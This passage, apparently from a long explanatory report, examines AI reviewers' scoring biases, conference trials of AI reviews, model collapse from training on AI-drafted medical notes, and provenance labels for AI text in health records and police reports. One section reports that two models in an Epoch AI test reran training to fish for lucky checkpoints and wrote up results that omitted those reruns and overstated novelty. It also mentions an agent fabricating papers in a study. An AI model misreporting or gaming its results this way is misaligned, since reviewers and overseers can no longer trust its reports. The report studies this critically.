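Some of the improvement was real. Annotators judged that revision had improved 81 (47%) of 174 problems in the AI papers that could be fixed by editing the text. But the higher scores probably exaggerate the improvement. Only low-scoring papers were revised, and a paper that was unlucky the first time will tend to score higher the second time, even if unchanged. Revision also put more of each human paper into a model's words.

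That change alone can raise a score. Li and colleagues had an LLM polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. Once it had polished 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain nearly as large as the original gap between human and AI papers.

### Style and admitted doubt

One of the two explanations Li and colleagues offer for the reviewers' preferences is a bias towards features of AI prose. In their sample, AI papers had shorter sentences, longer words and a more varied vocabulary than human papers. They measured variety as the proportion of distinct words, which was 0.43 in AI papers and 0.26 in human ones. That proportion falls as a text gets longer and words recur, and the AI papers were shorter, so length may explain part of the difference.

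The second explanation is an aversion to critical statements. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative words, such as those about bias, risk or limitations. AI papers scored higher when their abstracts contained more of these words, but those abstracts kept a positive tone throughout.

Counting negative words in this way doesn't distinguish papers whose subject is negative from papers that admit their own results are uncertain. A study of attacks on AI systems, for example, may use many negative words and still be confident in its results. If a judge penalises admissions of uncertainty, authors can get a better score by leaving them out, much as a treatment request might omit details that could lead the insurer to refuse it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that authors had disclosed, but their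 own experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

Researchers could separate a preference for AI-polished style from a preference for less doubt by having AI reviewers score four versions of each paper, in the original and AI-polished wording, each with and without the paragraph on limitations. A preference for style would raise the polished versions' scores with or without that paragraph. A preference for less doubt would raise the scores of the versions without it, in either wording. The researchers would also have to check that the polishing hadn't turned "may improve accuracy" into "improves accuracy", which changes both the style and the doubt.

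### The same question in real reviews

Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviews with substantial AI text scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. When the researchers compared different reviews of the same paper, that 0.38-point difference shrank to 0.10, which could be due to chance.

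Much of the apparent favouritism came from leniency towards weak papers. When a separate human reviewer had rated a paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so they received this leniency more often.

This can look like favouritism even when a judge treats all papers the same. Human reviewers gave human-written papers an average of 5.12 and AI-assisted papers 4.15. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those averages by 1.38 points for human-written papers and 2.35 for AI-assisted ones.

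When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Reviewers who used an LLM were better than GPT-4o at telling strong papers from weak ones, so they apparently did not just accept the LLM's rating. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

These results don't rule out a small preference for AI-assisted papers. One analysis still found such a preference among papers of middling quality, and the detector classified few papers as AI-assisted. The results also don't necessarily conflict with *LLM-REVal*, because a model wrote each of its AI papers from start to finish, while people at ICLR mostly used AI to help with their own work.

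### AI reviews beside human ones

The largest trial of official AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in five stages, including checks of its evaluations and correctness. The system could run code and search the web, and it critiqued its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar a paper.

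Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a five-point scale of agreement, they rated AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising new points (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They also rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors themselves (0.22). Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

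The survey measured how useful people found the reviews, not whether the errors they reported were real. Participation was voluntary. Authors may also have preferred the AI reviews because these gave no scores or recommendations and so couldn't count directly against a paper. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

AI can also comment on a human review before the authors see it. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers who received such comments revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a survey in which 56% of reviewers from the same conference opposed official AI-generated reviews.

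Tests on past papers tend to be less favourable to AI. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one benchmark in which models did well on individual aspects of reviewing, but none matched people's balanced performance across them.

ICML had one policy that allowed reviewers to use AI help and another that banned it. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors would allow AI help and randomly moved 10% of them to the policy that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed AI help, and area chairs rated them very slightly better, perhaps partly because of their length.

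This is good evidence that the choice between these two rules made little difference to decisions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI help itself, because so many reviewers broke the rules. In a companion trial that randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, detection software classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% without it. Because the two groups differed by only 13 percentage points, comparing their scores would show only about an eighth of any real effect of AI.

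### Catching errors in a convincing paper

*BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on papers fabricated by an AI agent, and the reviewers accepted many of them. They sometimes raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still recommended acceptance. Asking them to look for fabrication helped only slightly.

Human reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

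The newest test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), compares different kinds of AI reviewer. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, so they knew what a reviewer should find. A paper withdrawn by its authors, by contrast, may contain mistakes besides the known ones, as *FLAWS* (2025) notes. The researchers also ran the reviewers on clean copies to count false alarms.

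Zubeldia and colleagues built one of the twelve systems, SKEPTHICAL, which retrieved cited papers, checked algebra with software and ran code to test numerical claims. It was better than the others at finding citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was no better at this than the best single model, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that tools help when they supply something the model lacks.

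### When the write-up leaves out the failed runs

A write-up can mislead a reviewer even if its numbers are real. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to invent a better way of training a model. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent method developed by humans, after adjustments for slower training and improper score increases. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

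Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5's working notes described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

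A reader can't see the problem from the best result alone. Suppose a new method scores 50 on average, the same as the standard method, and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. A reviewer who sees only that run has reason to believe the new method is better. The other nine scores would show that it isn't, and a fresh run would reach 51.5 only about one time in 15.

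So what a judge can catch depends on what it has access to:

| Problem in the paper | Judge with only the write-up | Judge that can check further |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a derivation | Can find it by working through the steps | Can test the steps with algebra software |
| Citation that doesn't support the claim | Can find it only if it knows the cited work | Can retrieve the cited work |
| Old method presented as new | Can find it only if it knows the earlier work | Can search for earlier work |
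| Best of many runs presented as typical | Usually can't tell | Can inspect all the runs or make new ones |
| Invented results | Can spot only contradictions or implausible numbers | Can rerun the experiment |

Running a paper's code once may not be enough to check its reported score. If the code fixes the random choices made during training, it can produce the same lucky score every time, so the judge has to change those choices and run it again.

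Formal mathematics allows a stricter check. If an author writes a proof in a language that a proof checker can read, the software tests every step, and fluent prose does not affect the result. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A proof checker can help judge a paper's correctness but not its significance, which ICLR's organisers treat as separate and call entirely subjective.

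Some outside checks are practical for a whole conference. For ICLR 2026, organisers used software to check the references in submissions against bibliographic databases and web searches. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the conference desk-rejected those confirmed to contain invented references (ICLR, 2026).

Rerunning large experiments takes far more computing time. A conference could not spend 3,000 GPU-hours on each of 24,000 papers, but it could rerun the experiments in a random sample and ask all authors for a complete log of their runs. The computing system would have to create that log automatically, because a model that leaves failed runs out of a paper could leave them out of a log it wrote too.

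## Medical records as training data for the next models

A conference reviewer or an insurer reads a record to decide one case. A hospital can also train its next model on many signed notes, as Song and colleagues did with 592 emergency cases. For training, omissions that recur across the notes matter more than a single wrong dose.

If an earlier model drafted the medical notes used for training, the next model learns partly from the earlier model's output. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Researchers can reliably produce it in experiments, but they disagree about how much it threatens models in practice, where developers usually add new AI text to old human text instead of replacing it.

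### A bell curve redrawn from its own samples

Suppose a hospital's model is only a bell curve for one blood test, described by an average and a variance (the average squared distance from the average). The hospital fits the curve to 20 real patients. It then draws 20 invented patients from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the invented ones, and repeats.

The new curve tends to be narrower than the last. Call the old curve's average μ and its variance σ². The 20 new values lie at an expected squared distance of σ² from μ. But the hospital measures their distance from the sample's own average, which sits closer to them than μ does. The sample's average misses μ by an expected squared distance of σ²/20, and the measured variance is lower by exactly that amount:

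expected new variance = σ² − σ²/20 = 0.95σ²

Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.95. After 20 generations it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36% of the original.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by 19 instead of 20 when they calculate the variance. That keeps the expected variance constant, but the actual variance still rises in some generations and falls in others, and these changes multiply. A 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with the correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

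Now suppose the hospital keeps every earlier patient, real or invented, and adds 20 invented ones each time. In generation t, the new patients make up 1/t of the pool. They are about as spread out around the old average as everyone else, so the variance falls only because the pool's average moves. The new patients' average misses the old one by an expected squared distance of σ²/20, where σ² is now the pool's current variance. The pool's average moves by 1/t of that miss, which makes the expected squared move σ²/(20t²). So generation t multiplies the expected variance by

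1 − 1/(20t²)

For samples of size 20, the factor is 0.95 for the first generation, 0.9875 for the second and 0.994 for the third. The losses shrink so fast that their total stays limited. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Collapse or Thrive?* that for samples of size n, the product of all these factors is sin(π/√n) / (π/√n), which is 0.92 when n is 20.

| Generation | Expected variance if the hospital discards old data | Expected variance if it keeps all data |
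|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% |
| 5 | 77% | 93% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% |
| 20 | 36% | 92% |
| Long run | 0% | 92% |

### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a result more than two standard deviations above the average points to a serious disease. On the original curve, about 1 patient in 44 has such a result. After 20 generations without the old data, the standard deviation is about 60% of what it was. The same result is now 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 invented patient in 2,400 has it. If the hospital had kept all its data, the figure would be 1 in 54. Patients near the average remain common either way, so someone who looked at a few typical cases would not notice the change.

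A diagnosis can also disappear in one step. If a model writes 1,000 notes and a condition belongs in one note in 1,000, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. For a condition that belongs in one note in 100, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A later model that learns only from those notes cannot recover a lost condition. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a word takes to disappear from a chain of models is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred five times would disappear in about a twentieth of the time taken by one that occurred 100 times.

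Hospitals usually start from a general model whose training data already included rare diseases. The model would retain that information, but it could learn from the hospital's notes not to record those diseases.

### The dispute in 2024

Shumailov and colleagues first circulated their findings in 2023. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

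In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such experiments mostly replaced the old data in each generation, whereas real training sets tend to accumulate it. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Prediction errors grew when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

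The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a set of new AI stories that grew to match the growing pool, the models still got worse, though more slowly. In a simple mathematical version, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if a same-sized set replaces the old data each time. If the replacement set keeps getting larger, the error grows with the logarithm of that number. If the original data remain in the pool, the error stays below a fixed limit.

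Two facts make these results less reassuring for medicine. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the starting data probably had fewer oddities than human writing does. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it. The later models still produced men and women, but without glasses or accessories. A hospital would have more reason to worry about this kind of lost detail than about gibberish.

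Kazdan and colleagues got the same result in three other settings. They also tried a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size, because a developer may be unable to afford training on everything. Performance was worse than with the full pool, but it usually levelled off. They concluded that collapse seems unlikely if AI text accumulates while people keep producing new data.

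### Where the dispute stands now

Few researchers now think that training on AI text automatically causes collapse. In the theory summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep and how the training set grows. Keeping old data helps a great deal, but the proofs that it prevents collapse rely on further mathematical conditions.

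Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance over successive generations, and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the term for a decline to the point of uselessness. Their results fit both views. When they had more than 1,024 real examples for fine-tuning, adding AI-written ones almost always made the model somewhat worse. With fewer real examples, a modest number of AI-written ones helped.

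In the newest theoretical work, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a pool like the one above, except that some of each new batch is real data and nobody knows which part. For each batch, they multiply the share that is real by the batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the true one if the sum of these products grows without limit, but not if it levels off. Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, meets this condition, and so does a share that falls towards zero slowly enough.

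But convergence can take a very long time. The estimated average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone when less than half of each batch is synthetic, but more slowly when the share is above half. If the batches are the same size, each new batch corrects only a fraction of the remaining error. When 90% of the data are synthetic, halving the average squared error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data are real.

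A bell curve is also easier to correct with real data than a medical model. Every new patient's record helps correct the curve's average and variance, but a model can learn to document a rare disease only from the records of patients who have it. A share of real data that quickly corrects the overall statistics could still leave the model poor at documenting rare diseases for years.

Other results suggest that a small share of real data may not be enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 study of image generators, errors built up across model generations when only 10% of each training set was fresh real data. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data eventually fails. Turgeman and Tirer's result seems to contradict this, probably because they assume that developers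 keep all the earlier data.

### Four generations of medical records

A medical study from January 2026 tested what happens when models learn from artificial records with no real ones mixed in. The researchers trained a first model on real data and had it produce artificial records. They trained a second model only on those records, and repeated the process until four generations had learned from artificial records alone. They did this separately for clinical text, X-ray reports and X-ray images.

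Each generation of text models started from the same general-purpose model, so only the artificial text could pass on a defect. *SIGMA* (2026) also restarts models in this way to isolate the effect of the data, but treats it as more realistic for each model to inherit the previous model's internal settings as well. In this respect, the medical study may understate the damage.

| | At the start | After four generations |
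|---|---|---|
| Different words in text-only X-ray reports | 6,025 | 62 |
| Different medical terms in those reports | 68 | 18 |
| Different words in reports written from images | 8,186 | 94 |
| Reports written from images that were unique | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Average detection rate for five critical findings | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Men in artificial X-ray images | 53% | 70% |

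The first two rows come from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 5,000 reports in each generation. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing. They report that the models converged on generic text regardless of architecture.

The result for reports written from images is more surprising, because the model saw the same 9,781 real chest X-rays in every generation and only the reports it learned from were artificial. It still learned to write nearly the same reassuring text whatever the image showed. The reports stayed about 68 words long, so the problem could not be detected from their length. A report gave false reassurance if it stated "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed something critical, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs.

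In the study's safety analysis, the share of reports with an invented finding stayed at about 20%, and the extra harm came from omissions.

The researchers trained an image generator on 5,534 X-rays. Common conditions, such as an enlarged heart, remained about as frequent in later generations, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became rarer. Patients' ages moved towards the middle. Software that learned to diagnose from 5,000 artificial images did worse on most conditions than software that learned from 5,000 real ones, with the largest drop for lung lesions. Adding 4,000 artificial images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently help.

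Finally, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, 25 from each of four model generations, until they considered them acceptable, without knowing which generation had written which summary. For the model trained on real summaries, their changes amounted to 56.8% of the text. That rose to 65.4% after one round of training on artificial summaries and averaged 87.6% in the two generations after that.

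The first model was already weak, starting at 56.8%. Judging by the later figures, a hospital would probably notice this kind of collapse. Physicians who had to rewrite nearly every summary would be unlikely to sign the drafts unchanged, and the hospital would have little reason to train another model on those drafts.

### Figures that disagree

The study gives conflicting numbers for some of its most striking results. In the safety analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another analysis of the same experiment, it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, so that nearly every report mentioned the condition.

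The fall to 30% fits the other safety results better. The average detection rate for the five critical findings was 8% in the last generation, so the five rates add up to about 40%. A rate of 95.2% for pneumothorax alone would raise the average to at least 19%.

The software that searched the reports may have produced the rise. In the safety analysis, it looked for a denial such as "no" only in the 30 characters before each finding. In the phrase "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so the software would record a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). If the other analysis used a similar search, a model that wrote this phrase in every normal report would seem to find a pneumothorax in all of them. The paper also classifies 95.2% of the last generation's reports as normal, the same percentage it gives for pneumothorax.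 This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't account for why the safety analysis wasn't affected in the same way.

The overall safety score, which combines detection, invented findings and usefulness, fell by 55%, from 0.843 to 0.381, according to a figure caption. The text gives the drop as 70%, but that cannot be right because it would leave a score of 0.25. With 8% detection and invented findings in 20% of reports, the score would be at least (0.08 + 0.80) / 3, or 0.29, even if the reports were completely useless.

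The paper gives the share of normal reports at the start as 40.1% in one place and 60% in another. It doesn't make clear whether the 40.3% for false reassurance is a share of all reports or only of reports for patients with a critical finding. If 95% of reports called the X-ray normal, nearly every patient with a critical finding received false reassurance, so 40.3% makes more sense as a share of all reports. None of this changes the direction of the results, but it is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

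### What a quarter of real data changes

The main experiments assume that no real record survives the first generation. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on mixtures in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the reports in each generation were real, and measured the result with perplexity.

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text. For each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the measure uses the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

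perplexity = exp(−average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, and 1 means perfect prediction.

The table shows the fourth generation's perplexity on real X-ray reports. The last column, from the image experiment, shows how far the patients' ages had shifted from the real distribution.

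| Real data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Shift in patients' ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

The first model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4, which means it typically gave the correct next word a probability of about 18%. Without real data, the fourth generation had a perplexity of 211.5, or a typical probability of about 0.5%. When a quarter of the training data was real, that probability was 12%. The 211.5 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 209, but the real data clearly prevented most of the damage on this measure.

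Adding real data did much less for variety. With 25% real data, the models' reports contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 when there was no real data. The same mixture did not improve the ages in the images. A model can apparently predict real reports fairly well and still keep writing the same report when asked for a new one.

Some of that repetition may come from how the researchers generated the text. They gave GPT-2 only an opening marker and the word "Findings:", with no information about a patient. The model chose each next word from at most the 50 most likely, at a *temperature* of 0.7. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a lower temperature made models deteriorate faster when new data replaced old. The image-to-text model searched for the most probable report, which also makes unusual reports less likely.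 More varied sampling might therefore have slowed the collapse.

Perplexity is also a limited measure for medicine because it depends on wording as well as facts. A model that recorded every finding in the phrasing of an AI scribe would still have a higher perplexity on human-written notes. The missed findings on real X-rays are better evidence of clinical harm, but the researchers measured them in models trained without any real reports. We don't know how much false reassurance there would have been if 25% of the training data had been real reports.

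### More data, or better data

The researchers also tried adding more artificial reports, from 10,000 in the first generation to 25,000 in the fourth, but this didn't help. Perplexity on real reports reached 346.6, although these figures are too uncertain to show that the extra reports did harm. The reports contained slightly more variety, with 84 different words instead of 62. For images, five times as much data improved quality by about 10%, but the share of men still rose to 74%. These results agree with what Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw when they enlarged a purely artificial training set.

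Filtering worked better. The researchers used a separate model to measure how similar the reports were, then kept the artificial reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. With the share of real data still at 25%, the models used 93 different words instead of 43, and medical terms were 65% as frequent as in the first model's reports, up from 49%. Perplexity hardly changed. In the image experiment, a similar filter improved quality by 40%, to nearly the level of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data.

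This filter needs a set of reports known to be real, which a hospital has for the years before it bought an AI scribe but not necessarily for later ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) is an attempt to detect AI text in unlabeled training data, but Turgeman and Tirer note that nobody can yet do this reliably. Filtering would be far easier if the chart recorded which passages a model had written.

A hospital with a large archive might do better to leave out AI-drafted notes. Kazdan and colleagues found that once they had more than 1,024 real examples, training on real data alone could beat training on a mixture of AI-written examples and ten times as many real ones. But their AI-written examples came from a small model answering general questions. An archive from before AI scribes would also lack records of new drugs and diseases, and the newest notes are the most likely to have started as AI drafts.

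### How close hospitals are to these mixtures

No hospital is known to train a model on a dataset like the one in the main experiments. In the AMA's survey from early 2026, 28% of US physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Even if a model drafted every note those physicians signed, and they wrote as many notes as other doctors, roughly 72% of new notes would still have no AI draft. The closest tested mixture has 75% real data.

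Some hospitals use AI much more. Suppose a hospital has ten years of human-written notes when it buys an AI scribe, and the scribe then drafts 70% of its new notes, about the share of UCSF physicians who use one. If the hospital produces the same number of notes each year, the share of notes in the training set written without AI depends mostly on how far back the set goes.

| Years after buying the scribe | Human-written share if it trains on all notes | Human-written share if it trains on the last two years |
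|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% |
| 20 | 53% | 30% |

A developer who uses only recent notes, perhaps because treatments change, immediately gets close to the study's 25% mixture. A scribe company that trained only on the notes its customers sign could have almost no notes written without AI. The replace-or-accumulate dispute is therefore about an ordinary choice of which years of data to include.

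These shares also depend on the assumption that an AI-drafted note is as empty as the study's artificial reports. GPT-2's reports described no real patients, while a scribe drafts from a conversation with one, and each visit adds new facts. Real input alone may not be enough, since the model in the image experiment stopped using the X-rays. But a scribe's task is easier than interpreting an image, because the scribe can copy the patient's words. When Liu and colleagues had models rephrase hospital notes five times in a row, the notes lost detail without collapsing, although no model was trained on the results between rounds.

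### What clinicians' editing changes

Hospitals would normally train models on signed notes, which a clinician has had the chance to correct. The January study doesn't test this practice. Its physicians edited the summaries to show how bad they were, and no later model was trained on the edited versions.

A simple calculation suggests that even imperfect editing could matter a lot. Suppose human-written notes always record a certain symptom when a patient mentions it. Each new scribe records it 90% as often as the notes it learned from, the clinicians restore some of the omissions before signing, and the next scribe learns only from those signed notes. If r is the share of signed notes that record the symptom and c is the share of omissions that clinicians restore, then

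next r = 0.9r + c(1 − 0.9r)

| Omissions that clinicians restore | Symptom recorded after ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% |
| A tenth | 58% | 53% |
| A third | 83% | 83% |
| Half | 91% | 91% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. The symptom eventually disappears from the records if clinicians never edit them, but with any steady amount of editing its rate settles above zero, because clinicians bring facts from the visit back into the training data each time. Their corrections have the same effect as fresh real data in the mixtures.

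*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) relies on a similar idea. A model generates new questions, a stronger, trusted source answers a selection of them, and each new model trains on all the checked examples so far. A busy clinician is a less dependable checker than that method assumes, and may overlook the same symptoms that the scribe tends to omit. If clinicians restored half of all omissions but never those of one symptom, that symptom would follow the first row of the table.

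Editing probably preserves facts better than it preserves variety in wording. The clinicians in Guo and colleagues' sample seldom changed the style, and those in Song and colleagues' experiment kept much of the draft's wording. Later models would then learn increasingly uniform phrasing, even if the facts remained intact. That could be harmless, or even useful to a reader who wants every note in the same format, unless the standard phrasing can't accommodate an unusual detail.

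Researchers could test this with a health system that records its visits and stores both the draft and the signed version of each note. They would train one model on notes clinicians wrote without AI, one on raw drafts and one on signed notes, then use each model to draft the next set of notes and repeat for several generations. Checking the resulting notes against the recordings, especially for rare conditions, would show how much clinicians' editing reduces the loss.

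## Marking which parts of a record a model wrote

A hospital that wants to keep AI drafts out of its training data has to know which passages a model wrote. A specialist or an insurer's reviewer who relies on a single note also needs to know which system generated a sentence, what source it used and what a person changed afterwards. This information is generally called *provenance*.

### One note, sentence by sentence

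Suppose the scribe again drafts a note for the patient with the blood-pressure drug, gives her dose as 50 mg and leaves out her breathlessness. This time the doctor corrects both errors, then copies a line from last year's note. The signed note includes these five sentences:

| Sentence in the signed note | How it got there | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Home blood pressure averages 135/85. | Scribe's draft, unchanged | The patient's words in the recording |
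| Takes 25 mg of the drug daily. | The scribe wrote 50 mg and the doctor changed it | The patient's words, as the doctor remembers them |
| Gets out of breath on the stairs. | The doctor added it | The patient's words, as the doctor remembers them |
| Walks two miles a day without difficulty. | The doctor copied it from last year's note | What the patient said a year ago |
| Lungs clear. | Scribe's draft, unchanged | Nothing in the recording |

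A simple "written by AI" flag would miss the line about walking, which is the one most likely to mislead. A specialist who reads that line may think the breathlessness is minor, unless the chart shows that the line is a year old. Counting the words the model wrote wouldn't help much either, because the doctor supplied the one word that matters about the dose and the model wrote the other six.

Knowing what a sentence is based on is therefore often more useful than knowing whether a person or a model worded it. This fits the bloat experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which AI rewording did no measurable harm by itself. Knowing the sources also helps a reader avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the chart shows that a visit note and a referral both come from one recording, an insurer's reviewer can treat them as one piece of evidence.

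### A label for health data

HL7 International develops standards for exchanging health data. Its FHIR standard divides a patient's data into *resources*, such as a test result or a care plan, and each resource into fields. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how software should mark resources that AI has produced or changed, at two levels of detail.

At the basic level, software must label every resource that AI influenced, even if AI changed only one part of it, by putting the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") in the security field at the top of the resource. Other programs can check that field without knowing what kind of resource they are reading. The label does not show how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. Software can also label individual fields to show which ones AI affected.

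The more detailed level is an optional provenance record. It can list the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the system received, and the people who checked the output. It can also link to a model card, the developer's description of the model and its training data.

If the invented patient's note had a single label covering all of it, the specialist would learn only that AI had contributed something. If the software stored her dose in a separate field, it could label that field, and the provenance record could list the doctor as the reviewer. But one field can hold several paragraphs, and the labels don't show which sentences in it AI wrote. The line about walking would need no AI label, because people wrote and copied it.

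The provenance record could be most useful after someone discovers an error. In the tests of commercial scribes described earlier, one product replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine. If a hospital learned that one version of its scribe often made this mistake, it could use the record to find the notes that version had drafted. With labels alone, it would have to check every note that any AI system had influenced.

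HL7 put a version of the guide to a ballot in January 2026. That version left the label optional because tags ["may have adverse effects"](HL7) in some uses.

In the current working version, HL7 has made the label compulsory and removed experimental codes. This version is numbered 1.0.0 and has the status "trial use", but HL7 says it is not yet an authorised publication.

At least one product already uses the guide. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes a German system that about ten doctors use in two practices. One model transcribes speech and another extracts data from the transcript for a doctor to approve. The developer saves the transcript separately with its own provenance record, so a reader can trace an error to the step that caused it. He had to work this out himself, because the guide had no instructions for chains of AI systems when its editors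 discussed it in August.

The labels are also only declarations by the software that produced the data, and the guide does not cover detecting undeclared AI text. US regulation has meanwhile moved towards less disclosure. Certified record software previously had to give users 31 facts about its predictive tools, such as who built a sepsis alert and how well it performed. A federal rule finalised in October 2026 ended that requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The requirement did not cover notes, so it would not have identified the scribe's sentences.

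### The first draft of a police report

California requires police agencies to keep the AI's original draft of a report, which HL7's guide does not require of hospitals. The California law, SB 524, passed in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025). One concern behind it was Draft One, an Axon product that writes police reports from body-camera audio. The digital-rights group EFF had reviewed police records and found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI wrote.

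Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, agencies must have a policy with these requirements for AI-assisted reports:

- The report names every AI program used and states that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The officer signs to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the AI worked from.

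Suppose the AI writes that a man shoved an officer, and the officer changes "shoved" to "stumbled into". A defence lawyer who gets both versions can see the change. The draft doesn't show whether the officer corrected a mistake or softened an accurate account, but the audit trail identifies footage that might show which. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's statement, so an officer who corrects the AI has not contradicted their own account.

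The bill originally covered all drafts, according to the California Legislature. The final law covers only the first, so if the officer has the AI rewrite a paragraph later, comparing the first draft with the final report can't show whether the officer or the AI wrote the new words. The audit trail doesn't have to include prompts or edits. The law also applies only to systems that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it apparently wouldn't cover an officer who typed notes into a general chatbot.

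| What a reader may want to know | HL7's label | HL7's optional provenance record | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI system? | No | System and version | Name of the program |
| Which words? | Whole resource or field | Whole resource or field | Partly, by comparing the first draft with the report |
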